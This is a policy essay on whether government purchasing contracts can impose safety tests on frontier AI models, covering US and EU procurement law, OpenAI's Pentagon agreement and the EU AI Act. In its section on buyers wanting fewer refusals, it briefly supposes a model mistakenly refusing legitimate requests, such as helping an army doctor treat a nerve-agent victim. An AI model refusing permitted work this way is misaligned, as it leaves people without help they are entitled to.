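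The agency could avoid part of the problem by buying staff access to every model the developer releases, which would give it an obvious reason to require tests of all of them. The contract still wouldn't cover models that the developer keeps for its own use. Congress could go further and write the all-models condition into purchasing law, since these limits mostly restrict what officials can do without Congress's permission.

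### Conditions on speech

The First Amendment also limits what the government can require of companies that want its money. Congress once required groups that received federal funds to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes. The Supreme Court ruled for them in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), holding that the government could decide which activities to fund but could not use the funding to control what the groups said outside the programme.

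That case involved grants, but contractors have similar protection. In 1996 the court ruled that a Kansas county could not drop a rubbish collector in retaliation for his criticism of county officials. Judge Lin relied on the protection against retaliation when she ruled for Anthropic in California.

The all-models rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because running a test is conduct rather than speech. A duty to report the results to the government in confidence also seems fairly safe. A requirement that the developer publish a statement that its other models were dangerous, or support a particular AI bill, would be harder to defend. A rule about what models may say to private customers would be harder still, though courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers.

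### When a state buys and when it regulates

US states face a further limit in areas where Congress has replaced state regulation with a federal system. Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. It barred Gould Inc. over violations by out-of-state divisions the company no longer owned. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law as "tantamount to regulation". Congress had given enforcement of labour law to a federal board, and Wisconsin was adding its own punishment.

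In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), the court allowed a Massachusetts agency to impose a labour condition on the cleanup of Boston Harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion over 10 years. Every contractor had to accept an agreement with the building unions that included a 10-year promise not to strike. The agency had a practical reason to avoid strikes because a judge had ordered the work to continue without interruption. The court held that the agency was acting as any owner of a large construction project might. The condition applied to one job, whereas Wisconsin had punished conduct unrelated to its own contracts.

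If California bought a chatbot for its benefits offices and required a dangerous-capability test of the underlying model, it would look like the owner of the Boston Harbor project. If it refused to buy from any developer that had an untested model, it would look much more like Wisconsin. For now the difference matters less than it did in labour law, because Congress hasn't created a comparable federal system for testing frontier models. If Congress did so and reserved enforcement for a federal agency, a California requirement covering all of a developer's models would be much more likely to be preempted than one covering only the model behind the chatbot.

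### The EU's subject-matter rule

EU law would probably forbid a condition covering all of a supplier's models. Under Directive 2014/24, both the criteria for choosing a supplier and the conditions for carrying out a contract must be linked to the contract's subject matter. The link can include how the supplier makes the product, so a French ministry could ask how a developer trained and tested the model behind its chatbot. But the directive's preamble says authorities should not require bidders to have a general policy on social or environmental responsibility.

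The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar demand in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003). Austria wanted about 22.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year for government offices, and gave bidders credit for the renewable electricity they could supply beyond that amount. The court ruled the credit unlawful because it concerned electricity Austria wasn't buying. A ministry that required tests of models it wasn't buying would make the same mistake.

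The ministry would have a better argument if the chatbot ran on a small model that the developer had trained on a larger model's answers. It could then treat the larger model as part of the production process and ask for tests of both. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 similarly requires the criteria for choosing a supplier to relate to the subject matter of the contract.

### Tillipman's objections

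A lawful condition may still be a poor way to govern AI. Tillipman argued in March 2026 that contracts with individual companies cannot provide the public debate, democratic accountability and durability of statutes. A limit that the Pentagon negotiates with one developer does not bind others. The parties can keep most of the text secret, and a new policy can quickly undo an earlier agreement. For example, the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under two restrictions until Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo in January made them unacceptable.

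Tillipman also points out that the government was removing many of its standard purchasing rules at the same time. With fewer default rules, more depends on what each company can negotiate, and a company that believes the government has broken the agreement may not get a remedy until long after the harm.

Her argument applies most strongly to surveillance and weapons, where the contract is supposed to restrain the government itself. A late remedy is less of a problem when the government enforces a safety obligation, because an agency can often stop using a model at once. The other objections still apply. Even if an agency negotiates excellent safety tests with one developer, they have no effect on a rival it never buys from, and the public may never learn the results.

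### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) illustrates these problems. The company published extracts from the agreement on 28 February, the day after reaching it. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Other terms required the Pentagon to follow existing surveillance law when handling private information, and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

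The Decoder reported that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and that some users cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude, which became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed".

On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Public pressure had improved the published terms within days, but only because OpenAI had chosen to publish some of them.

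The word "intentionally" could leave a large gap in the amendment. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find everyone who met a foreign suspect, using phone location data that the Pentagon has bought. The model returns 300 names, 200 of them American. The Pentagon could say that it was investigating the foreigner and did not intend to monitor Americans. A critic would reply that the Pentagon now has a record of where 200 Americans went and whom they met. The amendment also describes the tracking it prohibits as "deliberate", which doesn't settle the argument.

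Tillipman suggests two ways to narrow the gap. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include results like these when they are foreseeable, or require special handling whenever they appear. For example, the system could log every answer that identifies an American and hold it until a lawyer approves its use.

The agreement also leaves open who decides what the law requires. OpenAI says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own policy. The published extract gives a date for one weapons directive but not for the other laws and policies it mentions. Unpublished parts of the contract may fix all of them in their current form.

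Even if the rules stay the same, the Pentagon will usually be the first to interpret them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted limits based largely on laws and policies that the government applies, and it relies on its own safety software to catch violations. It also says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But standard federal terms normally require a supplier to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI did not say what kind of contract it signed, so outsiders can't tell how strong its right to terminate is.

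### What contracts can do better

Contracts are much quicker to write and correct than statutes. OpenAI and the Pentagon took three days to agree on new surveillance wording, and GSA took just over seven months to turn its first draft AI clause into a requirement. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Frontier developers released several generations of models in that time.

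A government can also try a contract term on a few suppliers before applying it to everyone. For dangerous-capability tests, an agency could try two methods with two developers and keep the method that finds more problems. GSA dropped its detailed "unbiased AI" requirements after companies and civil-liberties groups objected, which would have been harder if Congress had put them into law.

Supporters of purchasing rules also hope that other buyers will copy them. *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes an argument by the policy group Governing for Impact that contractor rules remain a broad and important tool despite growing scepticism in the courts. Cybersecurity offers some evidence that such rules spread. The federal cloud programme FedRAMP inspired StateRAMP, now GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments. A cloud company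 can use much of the same security work for both. But the copying took about a decade, and the buyers who copied were other public bodies with the same needs as the federal government.

The clearest example of a contract term spreading in AI is "any lawful use", which went from Hegseth's memo into the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, GSA's first draft clause and Google's later classified agreement. GSA withdrew its version, and the buyers all belonged to the same administration, so this is weak evidence that independent buyers would copy a good clause. But it shows that a contract term can reach several leading developers within months. No contractual test for dangerous capabilities seems to have spread in the same way.

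### What the EU AI Act adds

A statute can apply to developers that don't want the government as a customer. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whoever buys the models. This comes much closer to covering all of a developer's models than EU purchasing law would allow a contract to do.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. If a developer's documents don't give it enough information, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

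OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it earned that much every quarter for a full financial year, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be about $1.2 billion, six times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The Commission could choose a much smaller fine, but OpenAI would have to leave the EU market to escape the Act, because giving up government contracts would not be enough.

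| | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market |
| What the public can read | Extracts that OpenAI published | The whole law |
| Who can change it | The two parties, within days | EU lawmakers, usually over years |
| Who interprets it | The Pentagon first, with OpenAI's software as a check | The Commission, then the EU courts |
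| Known penalties | OpenAI says it could terminate | Fines and limits on selling the model |
| Military use | Covered | Excluded for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The exclusion in the last row seriously limits how far the Act could replace agreements like OpenAI's. A European army that wants limits on how its officers use a model still has to rely on a contract or national law. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

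### A buyer that wants fewer refusals

Unlike a typical regulator, a government agency that sets safety terms for its own AI supplier uses the product it regulates, and its staff notice every time a safeguard gets in their way. Suppose they send a model 10,000 requests in a month and it refuses 200, of which 190 were legitimate. The agency may hear 190 complaints. Nobody will complain about the other 10 refusals, and the people they protected won't know about them.

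The agency is right to want fewer mistaken refusals. If a model refuses to help an army doctor treat a nerve-agent victim, the supplier should fix that. But an agency under pressure to get work done may ask the developer to remove the whole safeguard, because that is quicker than identifying the mistaken refusals.

Hegseth made this preference official policy in his memo, telling the Pentagon that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GSA's March draft would have brought a similar approach to civilian agencies, as Jacobin's *Trump's Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* reported.

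Suppliers know that a government customer may want fewer safety restrictions. According to Tillipman, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he hoped its models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

The government could reduce the conflict by putting people who don't use the model in charge of the tests. CAISI, for example, could choose the dangerous-capability tests and decide whether a model passes, while the agency negotiated over refusals that affect its own work. The biodefence laboratory could then get access for approved researchers but couldn't waive the tests. Technical advice may be especially valuable to the Pentagon. Its lawyers told the California court in July that AI models are too "enormous and opaque"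 to evaluate like physical hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and answers to the same president as the Pentagon, so an administration that wanted fewer safeguards could tell it to choose easier tests. Congress could make that harder by setting minimum tests in law, requiring CAISI to publish the results, and barring agencies from waiving the tests in a contract.
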